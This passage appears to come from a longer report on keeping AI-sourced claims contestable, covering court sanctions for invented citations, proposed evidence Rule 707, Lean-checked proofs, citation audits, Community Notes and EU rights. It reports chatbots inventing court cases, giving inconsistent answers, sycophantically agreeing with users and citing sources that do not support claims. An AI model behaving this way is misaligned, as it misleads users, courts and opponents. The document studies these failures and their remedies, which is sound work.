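In the detective study, 242 participants explained their verdicts. Those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that looking for physical evidence made them more accurate, since some of the stories may have had clearer clues. But it fits the case of Newsom's photographs, where people could search the archive ChatGPT had named without deciding which chatbot was more trustworthy. A dispute about whether tax cuts pay for themselves can seldom be settled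 by checking something so easy to look up.

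## How courts keep expert claims open to challenge

Unlike someone comparing two screenshots alone, a judge gets help from the lawyers, because each side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. This help failed in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, where lawyers on both sides cited court decisions that AI had invented and neither side noticed the other's fake citations.

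Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. According to the *Sanctions Order* issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on June 8, 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the decisions cited in the parties' filings, four cited by the city and two by Withers. The city's lead lawyer had used AI research software, and Withers' lead lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts. Neither had checked the cases, and neither had their local co-counsel, whose signatures were also on the filings. All four lawyers first learned of the problem on December 10, 2025, when the court ordered them to explain it.

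Aycock cancelled the trial, removed all four from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. She also barred the two lead lawyers from appearing in the district for two years. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* quotes Rob Freund, a lawyer who follows such cases, as saying the two clients were in effect paying for ChatGPT "to argue against itself".

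An adversarial system has several chances to catch a false claim. Suppose the lawyer who writes a brief, the opposing lawyer and the judge would each catch an invented case 90% of the time, independently of each other. Only one in a thousand would get past all three. If both lawyers leave the checking to software that doesn't check, only the judge is left to catch invented cases, and one in ten gets through. In *Withers*, the two sides at least cited different invented cases, so a lawyer who looked up the opponent's cases would have discovered that they didn't exist. If two similar models gave both sides the same false authority, neither side would have much reason to challenge it.

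The city's lawyer stressed that she had stated the law correctly, even though the cases she cited were not real. Aycock gave her no credit and quoted an Alabama judge who had called the same defence "a stroke of pure luck" and warned that leniency would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions to skip checking. Courts want reasons the other side can test, and a correct conclusion with an invented source doesn't give them one.

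Punishment does not always stop lawyers from citing invented authorities. Two months after apologising to Aycock in person, Withers' lawyer cited more of them in a filing to a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

### Testing the method before the jury hears the result

Jurors can't easily check an expert's opinion, unlike the existence of a court decision, which anyone with a legal database can look up. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method before letting a jury hear the conclusion. It suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results and whether the field accepts it.

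Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to (a) help the jury, (b) rest on sufficient facts or data, (c) come from reliable principles and methods, and (d) apply them reliably to the case.

The main weakness is that the judge is usually a novice too. In a survey of 400 American state judges, published in 2001 by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of what makes a theory falsifiable, or of error rates. Judges have also left the problem to juries. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated Rule 702's requirements as points for the jury to weigh, rather than as conditions for hearing the expert. A 2023 amendment therefore made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets those requirements.

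This remedy carries over from human experts to machines better than the others do. It concerns the method and not the speaker's character, and error rates are easier to measure for a program than for a psychiatrist. But the error rate has to be measured on the task at hand. The city's lawyer in *Withers* told the court that her software was built to cover the places where her firm usually practised, and Mississippi was not one of them. She later said it should have covered the whole region. Even an excellent record on Texas law would have been little evidence of how accurate the software's answers were in that case.

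A court can also ask how a method works, but it may be impossible to explain how a large AI system reached a particular result. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, thinks such output should usually fail the test. It would make an exception if an expert can explain how the developers trained the system and show from validation studies that it seldom errs. This seems right, because judges let people rely on many instruments they couldn't explain, provided somebody has checked the readings.

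### Disclosure and cross-examination

In federal civil cases, a hired expert must normally give the other side a written report before trial. The report must include the expert's opinions, the facts and data behind them, recent cases in which the expert testified, and the expert's fee. The opposing lawyer can use it to prepare, perhaps with another expert's help, and then question the witness under oath in front of the jury.

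Cross-examination can work when the lawyer knows what to ask. Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Bull Kovera reported in 2015 that it helped mock jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, if the questions taught them why the study needed one. The usual alternative is to call an opposing expert, but jurors may then doubt the good testimony along with the bad. Both remedies cost money and depend on an opponent who does the work.

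In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in Saratoga County, New York, the parties disputed whether a trustee had cost a trust money by holding on to a property in the Bahamas. A witness who had calculated the damages said he had cross-checked his figures with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. So the other side did not have the question he had asked or the grounds for the answer, which disclosure is supposed to provide.

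The judge, Jonathan Schopf, tried Copilot himself. He asked what $250,000 would have grown to in a particular Vanguard fund between the end of 2004 and January 2021. Copilot gave a different answer on each of three court computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

The highest and lowest figures differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in a rough estimate of damages. But the question has one right answer, which a person could work out from the fund's published returns. Schopf's test showed that at least two of the three figures were wrong, but not whether the third was right. It was still a good test for a judge with a few minutes to spare, because a witness who gave three different answers to the same question would lose the jury's trust.

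Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it recommended that experts verify them. That answer deserves little weight because it is also chatbot output. Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a hearing on its reliability. He sits on a trial-level court, so other judges don't have to follow his ruling.

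In one respect, a chatbot is easier to question than a human witness, who wouldn't sit through a thousand versions of the same question. An opponent can repeat the question to a chatbot, reword it, slip in a false premise or claim to be on the other side. If each attempt begins a new conversation, the chatbot won't remember the earlier ones. The results can show how stable an answer is and whether it depends on who is asking, but not what produced the original answer. They may also come from a different system, because a company can replace a model between the day someone consults it and the trial.

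Furman's committee suggests other substitutes for cross-examination. An opponent could bring in test data or an expert critic, or show that the system had contradicted itself, much as lawyers attack the credibility of an absent person whose words are in evidence. The committee concedes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and proposes that judges tell jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. Such an instruction may do little. DiGiuseppe and Robison tried a quite similar one, a mild general warning about AI, and it had no detectable effect on how much ChatGPT persuaded people.

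### Changing who picks the expert, and what the expert knows

Cross-examination tries to expose bias after it has done its work. Three other remedies try to prevent it, or at least to weaken it.

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert who works for neither side. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not link the implants to the immune diseases that many plaintiffs blamed on them. A panel like this can tell a court what scientists in a field generally think, which two hired experts with opposite opinions can't do.

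Judges seldom use the power, however. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one in five federal judges had ever appointed an expert. Nearly all who had done so, and who reported on the outcome, said the case had come out in line with the expert's advice. Such influence is welcome if the expert is right, but if the expert is wrong, the losing party has to persuade a jury that the only neutral expert in the case is mistaken.

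People who ask Grok to settle an argument on X are treating it like a court-appointed expert, but no court has checked its qualifications, and either side can word the question. A single AI adviser needs more checking than two that disagree, because a single adviser that was wrong misled most of the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study.

Australian courts developed the second remedy, concurrent evidence, which lawyers there call hot-tubbing. The two sides' experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the trial they take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion in which they can question each other. It is harder for an expert to mislead a colleague in the same discussion than to mislead a lawyer, and the joint statement often shows that the real disagreement is small. The evidence for the method is mostly favourable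 reports from judges and experts who have taken part, which don't establish that the decisions were more accurate. An expert may also prevail just by being more forceful.

The joint statement would suit chatbots well. Two people with conflicting answers could ask both chatbots to list the points on which the answers agree, and then look up only the remaining points. The discussion would be less suitable because it restrains human experts through their concern for what colleagues think of them, whereas a chatbot may accept any objection, or none, depending on its instructions.

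The third remedy is to keep experts from knowing which side hired them. In a proposal by law professor Christopher Robertson, a litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion. The intermediary chooses a qualified expert and passes on the case file without saying which side asked. This removes the cue behind adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favor the side that hired them.

In an experiment published in 2012, Robertson and David Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions, jurors learned that one of the experts had been "blind" in this way. When neither expert was blind, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him. From 46%, that works out to about 63% finding negligence when the patient's expert was blind and about 30%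 when the doctor's was.

So litigants have a selfish reason to use blind experts, which is a great advantage in a reform. But the experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy. The researchers assigned the label "blind" at random, so jurors were giving extra credit for the label rather than for better testimony. A false claim of neutrality, like the one promoters of the Grok climate paper made, would presumably have worked just as well.

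Blinding also doesn't stop a litigant from commissioning several blind experts and showing the court only the most favourable opinion. To prevent this, the rules would have to make litigants reveal how many experts they had asked.

Blinding a chatbot is free. Two people can agree on a neutral description of their quarrel, leave out who is asking, and submit it together. This won't remove biases the chatbot has regardless of the user, and people who are angry with each other may not agree on a description. But it addresses the cause of sycophancy, and submitting the description jointly makes it harder for either person to keep asking until they get the answer they want.

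### Proposed Rule 707

All these remedies depend on there being an expert. If an expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence covers the tool as well. But the rule doesn't clearly apply if a technician who doesn't know how a facial recognition system works runs it and reports the match.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. He argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. The officer would be citing AI as people do on X, but with a person's liberty at stake.

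In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025), by a vote of 8 to 1 according to the law firm Proskauer. The rule covered machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A court could admit such evidence without an expert "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)" (quoted in Zierman, *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The ability to challenge the evidence was part of the idea from early on. Debevoise's *Federal Judicial Conference to Revise Rules of Evidence to Address AI Risks* (2025) notes that a judge might have to ask whether the opponent and independent researchers had enough access to the program to test it.

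The public comment period opened in August 2025. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Participants disagreed about whether the rule would keep unreliable AI output from juries, but nobody argued that juries should hear such output.

Supporters said the rule merely closed a loophole. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it, arguing that AI output often does the job of expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Opponents feared that a rule about evidence "without an expert witness" would encourage lawyers to submit AI output instead of paying an expert. In *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation predicted that the rule would lead to more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to this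 criticism in a comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this".

Roth has the stronger legal argument, since a rule that adds a test can hardly make the requirements easier to meet. But the opponents worry that lawyers who now assume they need an expert might read the rule as permission to do without one.

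People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department wrote that the rule would "serve little purpose", according to the same Law360 article. A witness at the January 2026 hearing had found no case in which anyone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). But Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Both sides may be right if these two groups were thinking of tools such as facial recognition and the others were looking for chatbots. Lexvisio (2026) lists another objection, that the rule would set off costly side disputes about the evidence before anyone reached the main dispute.

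On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the rule to meet several of these objections:

- It now covers "artificial intelligence" and not everything "machine-generated", a phrase that most commenters had found too broad.
- The side offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
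- That side must also give the opponent reasonable notice.

According to an explanatory note, judges should ask whether the system keeps records, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has learned as much about how it works as a human expert would have had to disclose. The Copilot figures in *Weber* would have failed nearly all of these tests. The redraft leaves one gap, which is acknowledged in the note. Once an expert has satisfied the judge before trial, a party might still be able to show the jury the AI's answer without calling a witness whom the other side can question.

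### Challenges also need grounds

The committee also has a second draft rule, 901(c), for evidence that one side calls a deepfake, a convincing forgery made with AI. It is relevant here because courts can make challenges too easy as well as too hard. If merely saying "that's AI" forced the other side to prove every video genuine, people with something to hide would say it routinely.

Under the draft, the challenger must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. If the challenger does so, the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Walton accepts a similar condition for some of his critical questions.

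Furman's report also describes how courts already handle the broader suggestion that nothing can be trusted. One federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake text messages, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. No one has the power to exclude such an argument online, so it can spread the general doubt that the second view predicts.

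The need for this rule looks slight so far. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That count would not include forgeries that nobody suspected.

### Where the rules stand

At the same May meeting, the committee decided not to send the new Rule 707 out for another round of comment because it wanted to hear from technologists and practising lawyers first. It reported this decision to its parent body for a meeting on June 3 and 4. Any version of the rule was by then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

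The committee scheduled that discussion for October 15, 2026, in Boston. The LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says its purpose is to decide whether either draft is necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. Neither draft has become a rule. The parent committee, which must approve a new draft before publication, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. The prospects for a rule look poor, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario may adopt rules sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules in November.

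Bellin would solve the American problem differently, by treating an AI's output as hearsay when a witness repeats it. Witnesses generally can't repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true, because the other side can't question the absent speaker. There are exceptions for statements that people tend to make carefully or honestly, such as routine business records. If the definition of hearsay covered AI, the police officer could not repeat ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception applied.

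Furman's committee set the hearsay rule aside because the rule relies on cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. That is a good reason to doubt that the usual remedy will work, but it is hardly a reason to admit the statement. The harder question for Bellin is whether the exceptions to the rule make sense for a machine. One exception admits what people blurt out in the shock of an event, on the theory that they had no time to invent anything. That theory doesn't fit a chatbot, which needs no time to invent something.

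## How AI systems and platforms could keep their claims open to challenge

A judge can refuse to let a jury hear an expert, but nobody can stop a relative from quoting ChatGPT in a family argument. Outside court, AI companies and platforms largely determine whether an opponent can find out what such a claim is based on and get it corrected.

### Claims that carry their own check

According to the third view, people who cite a chatbot often can't defend what they cite. That matters less if the claim comes with a check an opponent can run. Mathematics has such a check, and AI companies have begun to use it on a large scale.

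On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The three withdrawn manuscripts did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The author writes out the theorem and the steps of its proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a step with the wrong sign would normally fail.

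Readers can run this check without trusting OpenAI or even understanding the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a project's files record which versions of Lean and its libraries the code uses, so others can repeat the check. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question again may get a different answer. A checked proof is also equally sound however many attempts failed before it, whereas a chatbot's answer is weaker evidence the more times its user tried to get it.

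What the computer checks, however, is whether the proof establishes the statement in the code. A person still has to make sure that this is the statement in the paper. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement true but too weak would be more dangerous, because people could mistake a valid proof of it for a proof of the real theorem.

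For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers will therefore rely on somebody else to compile a proof this long, and on a specialist to read the statement. Those people have much less to verify than the whole proof.

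Most disputed claims can't come with a check like this because they depend on facts about the world as well as on logic. One example is the argument that carbon dioxide builds up in the air because people emit more carbon each year than the oceans and land absorb. A computer can check the subtraction, but the two amounts come from measurements. For claims about photographs, vaccines or taxes, the nearest substitute is usually a link to the source.

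### Links to sources

Chatbots have often mentioned sources without showing them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers from before November 2025, each containing something a user could check. In 31.9% of them the chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, or about 1.5% counting the other kinds of link and source list in the records. The records may have lost some sources that users saw on their screens, and chatbots that search the web have become more common, so the gap is probably smaller now.

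A link also helps only if the page supports the claim. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit of 98,020 claims, in which the cited sources gave too little support for about 11%. If that rate applied independently to each claim, an answer with ten claims would have about a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of containing at least one that its source didn't adequately support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which people found answers with more citations more credible, whether or not the citations supported them, so links that nobody opens can make unsupported claims more convincing.

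Errors can be hard to trace when several AI programs work on an answer together. In one case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a program that gathered material cited an OECD report for some pension figures that the report didn't support. A second program copied the figures and the citation unchanged into the final text. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked the first program's notes, which an ordinary reader never sees. The opposite also happens. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found claims that were supported by pages in the chatbot's search results, but the chatbot never cited those pages.

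A link may also lead to a page written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detector on pages that AI search engines had cited, and the detector labelled about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate, but a reader who follows a link to one may be checking one chatbot's answer against another's.

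Software can do some of the checking, but it has trouble with the mistakes that matter most, where the source is on the right subject but doesn't say what the chatbot claims. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker set to catch 90% of obviously unsuitable passages caught only 37% of the harder cases that people had marked as unsupported.

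Chatbots could make their claims easier to check by quoting, next to each link, the sentence they rely on. A reader could search the page for those words and see within seconds whether the quotation was invented. Quotations can still mislead out of context, and the source can be wrong. But the two sides would be arguing about what is in a document that both can look up, rather than whose chatbot is better.

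### Showing the question and hiding one's side

Screenshots often leave out what the user asked. A full record of the conversation would let an opponent see whether the user had pushed for the answer, and try the same question.

On X, part of this record is already public because people call on Grok in public posts. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such requests with Grok's replies from March to May 2025. Anyone reading the posts can see that two of their examples, "Is this true?" and "Define woke for this idiot", invite different kinds of answer. Other chatbots let users publish a conversation through a link, and people have shared enough conversations for researchers to build large collections.

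No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing the prompt makes arguments go better, and the prompt alone probably isn't enough. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) finds that context from earlier exchanges often makes a chatbot more agreeable, so an innocent-looking question can get a slanted answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that the way people reach a model also matters. An opponent who repeats the question through a developer interface may get a different answer than the app gave, even if nobody has cheated.

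A more useful sharing link would therefore also show the model's version, any custom instructions and stored details about the user, and how many times the user had already asked the question. Showing the custom instructions would have revealed that Collins and colleagues had filled their altered ChatGPT with fringe physics. Showing the number of earlier attempts would expose people who kept asking until they got the answer they wanted, although they could hide this by switching accounts. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since few people would want to publish everything they had told a chatbot about, for example, their marriage.

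Users can ask an AI system a question without revealing their side, and they need no one else's cooperation to do it. The principle is the same as blinding an expert witness. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Britain's AI Security Institute by comparing questions with statements of opinion. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the researchers tried 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-5 and found that turning statements into questions reduced the models' bias toward agreeing by 24%.

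Rewording a sentence this way takes little effort and helps, but most of the bias remains. Users who can't avoid mentioning an opinion can at least attribute it to someone else. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with wrong opinions considerably less when the prompt said "they believe" than when it said "I believe".

Users who want to test an answer often question the chatbot itself. Biswas and Lin found that people asked for support or objected in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers. But asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding these words could make models abandon correct answers. Newer models may do this less, but an opponent who gets a chatbot to change its answer this way has learned little about who is right. Asking for the source or repeating the question in a new conversation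 is a better test.

### Arguments in place of verdicts

Chatbots could also give people arguments to weigh instead of a verdict. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* did this for groups of four or five people, who spent ten minutes discussing whether doctors and hospitals should use AI. The researchers had collected arguments from 66 experts in politics, universities and civil society. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with these arguments and picked one that was missing at random. The bot posted it, beginning with "Have you considered".

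The researchers ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and counted the distinct arguments that people in each group raised or took up.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |
| Ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |

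The moderator versions raised the count in both experiments. In the second, the bot had no statistically significant effect when it appeared as a participant. Since the bot posted three arguments per discussion and the count rose by at most two, people may mostly have been repeating its arguments rather than thinking of new ones. That would still help a group that had overlooked those arguments.

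The bot didn't make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in groups with a bot felt they had less opportunity to take part, and those with a moderator bot rated the discussion as less representative of different views, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people dislike being interrupted in a ten-minute chat, or they notice how much the group has left out when they see a new argument.

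The topic suits this design because reasonable people disagree about it. On a question that specialists have settled, a bot that keeps adding missing arguments would soon be supplying arguments for the false side. Koehler's experiment with economists suggests that this could make people underestimate how much specialists agree. Such a bot would have to distinguish open questions from settled ones, which itself requires a verdict on each question.

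A chatbot can also argue against its user before the user argues with anyone else. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a chatbot that opposed participants' views changed their opinions more than one that reinforced their views, but participants tended to trust it less. Participants who had used the reinforcing chatbot used more agreeable language when they later talked with another person.

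These results are tentative, because the study divided only 83 people between these two chatbots and a third that presented both sides. The opposing chatbot also argued against everyone, including people who were right, so a larger change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. Its effect on trust is a problem for any company that might offer it, because users prefer chatbots that agree with them. A company could more easily make opposition optional, such as with a button that asks for the best case against the user's view, but the people who most need it would probably be the least likely to use it.

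In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several AI characters with different perspectives side by side. They argue that a single polished answer saves users the work of comparing views, and that several answers would leave that work to them. Their paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test the design on users.

When the same model produces all the characters, as it typically does, their agreement is worth very little as evidence. It is perhaps worth less than agreement among the nine separate models that Kohli found to be worth about two independent votes. Users could easily mistake four characters for four sources. The design seems better for questions of value, where users want to understand different positions, than for questions of fact, where they want to know which position is true. On factual questions, AI debate has the advantage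 that each side must answer the other.

### Approval across camps

X's Community Notes let users decide which corrections to show. Any contributor can propose a short note with sources under a misleading post, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To be shown, a note needs approval from contributors who have usually disagreed in their past ratings, not just a simple majority.

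To measure this, X fits a statistical model to all the ratings. In its basic form, the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n* is

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The model estimates a viewpoint $f_u$ for each rater and a slant $f_n$ for each note, and the product of the two captures approval that comes from shared views. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for slant. X shows the note if this exceeds a threshold.

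Suppose 80 raters are on the left ($f_u = -1$) and 20 are on the right ($f_u = 1$). All 80 on the left find one note helpful, and nobody on the right does. 70% of each group find a second note helpful. A majority vote would favor the first note, 80% to 70%. But if we leave $\mu$ and $i_u$ aside, the model attributes much of the first note's support to slant and gives it a helpfulness of only 0.5. The second note has no slant, so it scores 0.7 and ranks higher.

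This weakens the advantage of having one's own expert, because a note that pleases only one side will probably stay hidden. But X also won't show an accurate correction that one side firmly rejects, so the system is likely to fail on some of the claims that divide people most.

AI can write the notes too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer that searched the web and X and posted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They used ratings from 42,521 contributors to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X labels AI-written notes, so the raters could know which ones an AI wrote.

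Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 100. Left-leaning raters favored the AI's notes by almost as much, but right-leaning raters by only about 1 point. Raters also tended to describe the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced. X still showed a smaller share of the AI's notes than of human notes.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
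|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X showed to everyone | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes that ended up rated unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The AI's notes were at a disadvantage because X gives AI writers a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings. X's model also pulls a note's score toward zero when the note has few ratings. In the last row of the table, which removes most of this difference, the AI's notes did slightly better.

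These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, so a well-written but inaccurate note could score highly. The AI's advantage was also small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, which matters because people often ask chatbots whether a picture is real.

AI writers have since supported 86% growth in the number of notes that X shows widely, mostly on posts where nobody had proposed a note, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes until it improves.

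Under this arrangement, an AI-sourced claim has to hold up to criticism from people with different politics before most readers see it. Grok's ordinary replies never go through this check. The arrangement also makes the note less independent of Grok. If Grok answers a question in a thread and then drafts the note on the same post, the reply and the note will tend to contain the same mistakes, and only the human raters can catch them before the note reaches the public.

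Bobek and colleagues found limited overlap between the posts on which users called Grok and those that received Community Notes. The posts that had both were usually prominent ones whose truth people wanted to check, and Grok typically answered before a helpful note appeared. But a note appears under the original post, where the whole audience can see it.

Bobek and colleagues consider Grok a complement to Community Notes. Glauser reports a more worrying interpretation, that people have submitted fewer notes since Grok arrived because they treat it as an alternative. Both could be right, because Bobek and colleagues found that calling on Grok didn't predict whether a post would later attract notes, but contributors might still be writing fewer notes overall. The study's data also cover only Grok's first 12 weeks as a public account.

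Cameron Martel, a Johns Hopkins University researcher whom Glauser interviewed, would combine the methods. AI could pass breaking news and other claims it can't easily verify to human fact-checkers, and users could rate the AI's own fact-checks. X could let users rate Grok's replies and score them the same way it scores notes. Most replies would get too few ratings for a reliable score, but scores matter most for the few that spread widely.

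### Rights to contest a decision

Ratings and links help an opponent only if a company chooses to offer them. Researchers on contestable AI study how to build the ability to object into AI systems from the start. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed this research and proposed a framework of useful features, including explanations, ways to request a human review, and tools that let outsiders examine a system. They focused mainly on automated decisions, such as those public authorities make about citizens.

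Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can state their case, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

A decision can still fall under the rule if a person rubber-stamps a computer's output. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The third view describes a similar problem, in which someone nominally makes a judgement but mostly passes on a machine's.

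Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask whoever used the system what part it played and what the main elements of the decision were.

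The high-risk rules are not yet fully in force. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes in June 2026, which *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises as mostly a way of buying time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now begin on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. It is less clear how the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same list. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

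Neither article helps someone who faces an AI-sourced claim in a public argument. When a bank turns down an applicant, it has made a decision about that person and has to answer for it. If a stranger quotes Grok to argue that climate change is natural, nobody has made a decision about the reader, and neither the stranger nor xAI owes the reader an explanation. The GDPR does let people demand correction of false personal data, which may help someone a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime, but not someone who objects to a false claim about vaccines.

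Mills reports that the AI Act's duties to disclose AI interactions took effect on August 2, 2026, as scheduled. People can learn from these disclosures that they are talking to a machine. But the Act's duties on users don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so someone who repeats a chatbot's answer to friends doesn't have to say where it came from.

A right to contest public claims would require someone to have a duty to respond. xAI could let people dispute one of Grok's replies on X, publish its answer, and attach any correction to posts that quote the reply. Organised groups might flood such a system with complaints, so xAI would have to require some evidence first, as the draft American rule on deepfakes does. The correction still wouldn't reach screenshots of the reply shared elsewhere, such as in a family chat.
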